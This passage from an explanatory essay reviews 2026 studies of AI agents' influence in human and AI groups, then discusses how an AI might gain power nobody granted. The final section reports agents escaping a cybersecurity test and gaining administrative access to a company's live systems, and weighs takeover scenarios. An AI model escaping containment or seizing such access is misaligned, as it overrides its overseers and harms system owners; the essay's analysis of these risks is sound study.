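The average trust rating was 5.22 for AI teammates and 5.47 for human teammates. That gap is about a third of the gap between supportive AI teammates (5.57) and those that argued (4.87). Supportive AI teammates scored slightly higher than the average human teammate. The study measured trust, not leadership, but a group that trusts a member is presumably more willing to follow that member's advice.

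### When AI agents join a group of people

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied influence more directly in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Groups of 24 spent forty rounds finding a common way to describe an abstract shape. In each round, members wrote a description and then saw that of a randomly assigned partner. The researchers varied how many members were AI agents.

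With three agents, the agents seemed to adapt to the people more than the people did to them, although the difference was not statistically significant. With eight or more, the people adapted more. With 18, the agents supplied all the concepts in the final description, by the researchers' measure. Human-led groups used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while agent-led groups used "triangle" and "square".

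People were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they believed to be an AI, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. This reluctance disappeared when agents were a large majority, even though people in that condition agreed less with the final description. They seem to have gone along with the majority without being persuaded.

The agents' ability made some difference to their influence. Agents that ran on a smaller, weaker model had less influence, apparently because they could not keep their descriptions consistent from round to round. When the researchers told agents to stick to their own descriptions, those agents had more influence over the group's concepts, but the group reached less agreement.

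These results need to be tested with more groups. The finding for the smallest share of agents comes from only three agents, so some of the differences between shares may be due to chance. The members also had no conflicting interests and little reason to care what they called the shape.

### Influence among AI agents

Minegishi and colleagues studied AI agents instead of people, using a task with no correct answer. Groups of 24 agents exchanged meaningless five-letter labels until they agreed on one. Each group contained three models from the same family, such as a large, a medium and a small version, and each model started with its own label. In all seven families, the group settled most often on the strongest model's label. For Google's Gemma 4, this happened in 78 percent of trials, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. When three models of similar size from different families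 competed, none had a clear advantage.

Minegishi and colleagues think the stronger models won by being consistent. A strong model kept using the label most common in its memory, even after receiving some others, while weaker models changed sooner. No label was better than another, so the stronger models could not have won by having better ideas. This suggests that greater capability can bring influence without better judgement, much as confidence does among people.

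However, stronger models do not always prevail. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had one model classify a text, for example as sarcastic or literal, then showed it another model's opposite answer and explanation and asked it to decide again. They tested seven models on almost 240,000 texts. Models often changed their answers, but larger models were not consistently better at persuading different models or resisting them. The result depended more on which model received the argument than on which model gave it. The larger Gemma model almost always gave consistent answers about sarcasm alone, yet it was the easiest to sway.

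The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Laustsen and colleagues allowed only one exchange, which gives a persistent model little time to persuade the others. They also used texts that the models could argue about. But together the results show that the more capable agent does not automatically get its way.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which resembles the research on speaking time. In 5,947 discussions, AI agents, each representing a simulated person, decided how to divide a budget among four priorities. The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget came to what its person had wanted.

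Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their instructions were to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Instructions to rely on logical arguments instead of personal stories made no detectable difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least, while those based on the three other models had about equal influence.

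Random assignment makes this better causal evidence than most studies of human speaking time, because an agent's status could not have determined how long its messages were. But a separate AI model drafted the budget after each round, and long messages may have influenced that model without persuading the other agents. The result therefore does not show that the other agents treated anyone as a leader.

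*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) simulated elections among AI agents. The agents most often elected candidates whose assigned personalities rewarded the group. AI agents, like people, can evidently choose leaders for reasons other than intelligence. But none of these experiments included an agent vastly more capable than all the others, which is the case in dispute.

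### Power that nobody grants

The inference from human leaders to AI is weakest for cases where an AI gains power that no one has granted it. The correlations come from groups and organisations in which other people accepted or appointed the leader, so they provide almost no evidence about taking power against others' wishes.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, compares most human power to holding a key. A billionaire can move money because the bank recognises a signature, and a king can rule because he inherited the right token. The essay compares intelligence instead to the skill of a hacker, who gains access that nobody meant to give. It accepts that people rarely make large jumps in power this way, and that they usually gain power by already having some. Politicians may underestimate what a superintelligent AI could do because their own experience is mostly of holding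 keys. The essay also raises the possibility that self-taught researchers, who admire genius, overestimate what such an AI could do.

AI agents have already gained access that nobody gave them. Minegishi and colleagues cite an incident in which agents coordinated with one another, escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, and obtained administrative access to the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The correlation between IQ and leadership would not have helped predict this. Still, breaking into one company's computers is very different from controlling a country, and the owners of a system can usually lock an intruder out once they notice it.

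Understanding AI gives two reasons to doubt that an AI could go much further. Chess players start with equal resources, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, but an AI that tried to take over would start with far less than governments and large companies. People could also use other AI systems to defend themselves. A weak chess player who copies the moves of a strong program will win about half the time against that same program. An AI's advantage therefore depends on how far ahead it is of people helped by the second-best AI.

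This defence depends on the second-best AI being nearly as capable as the best and willing to help. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. If they are right, the defending systems might be no more trustworthy than the attacker.
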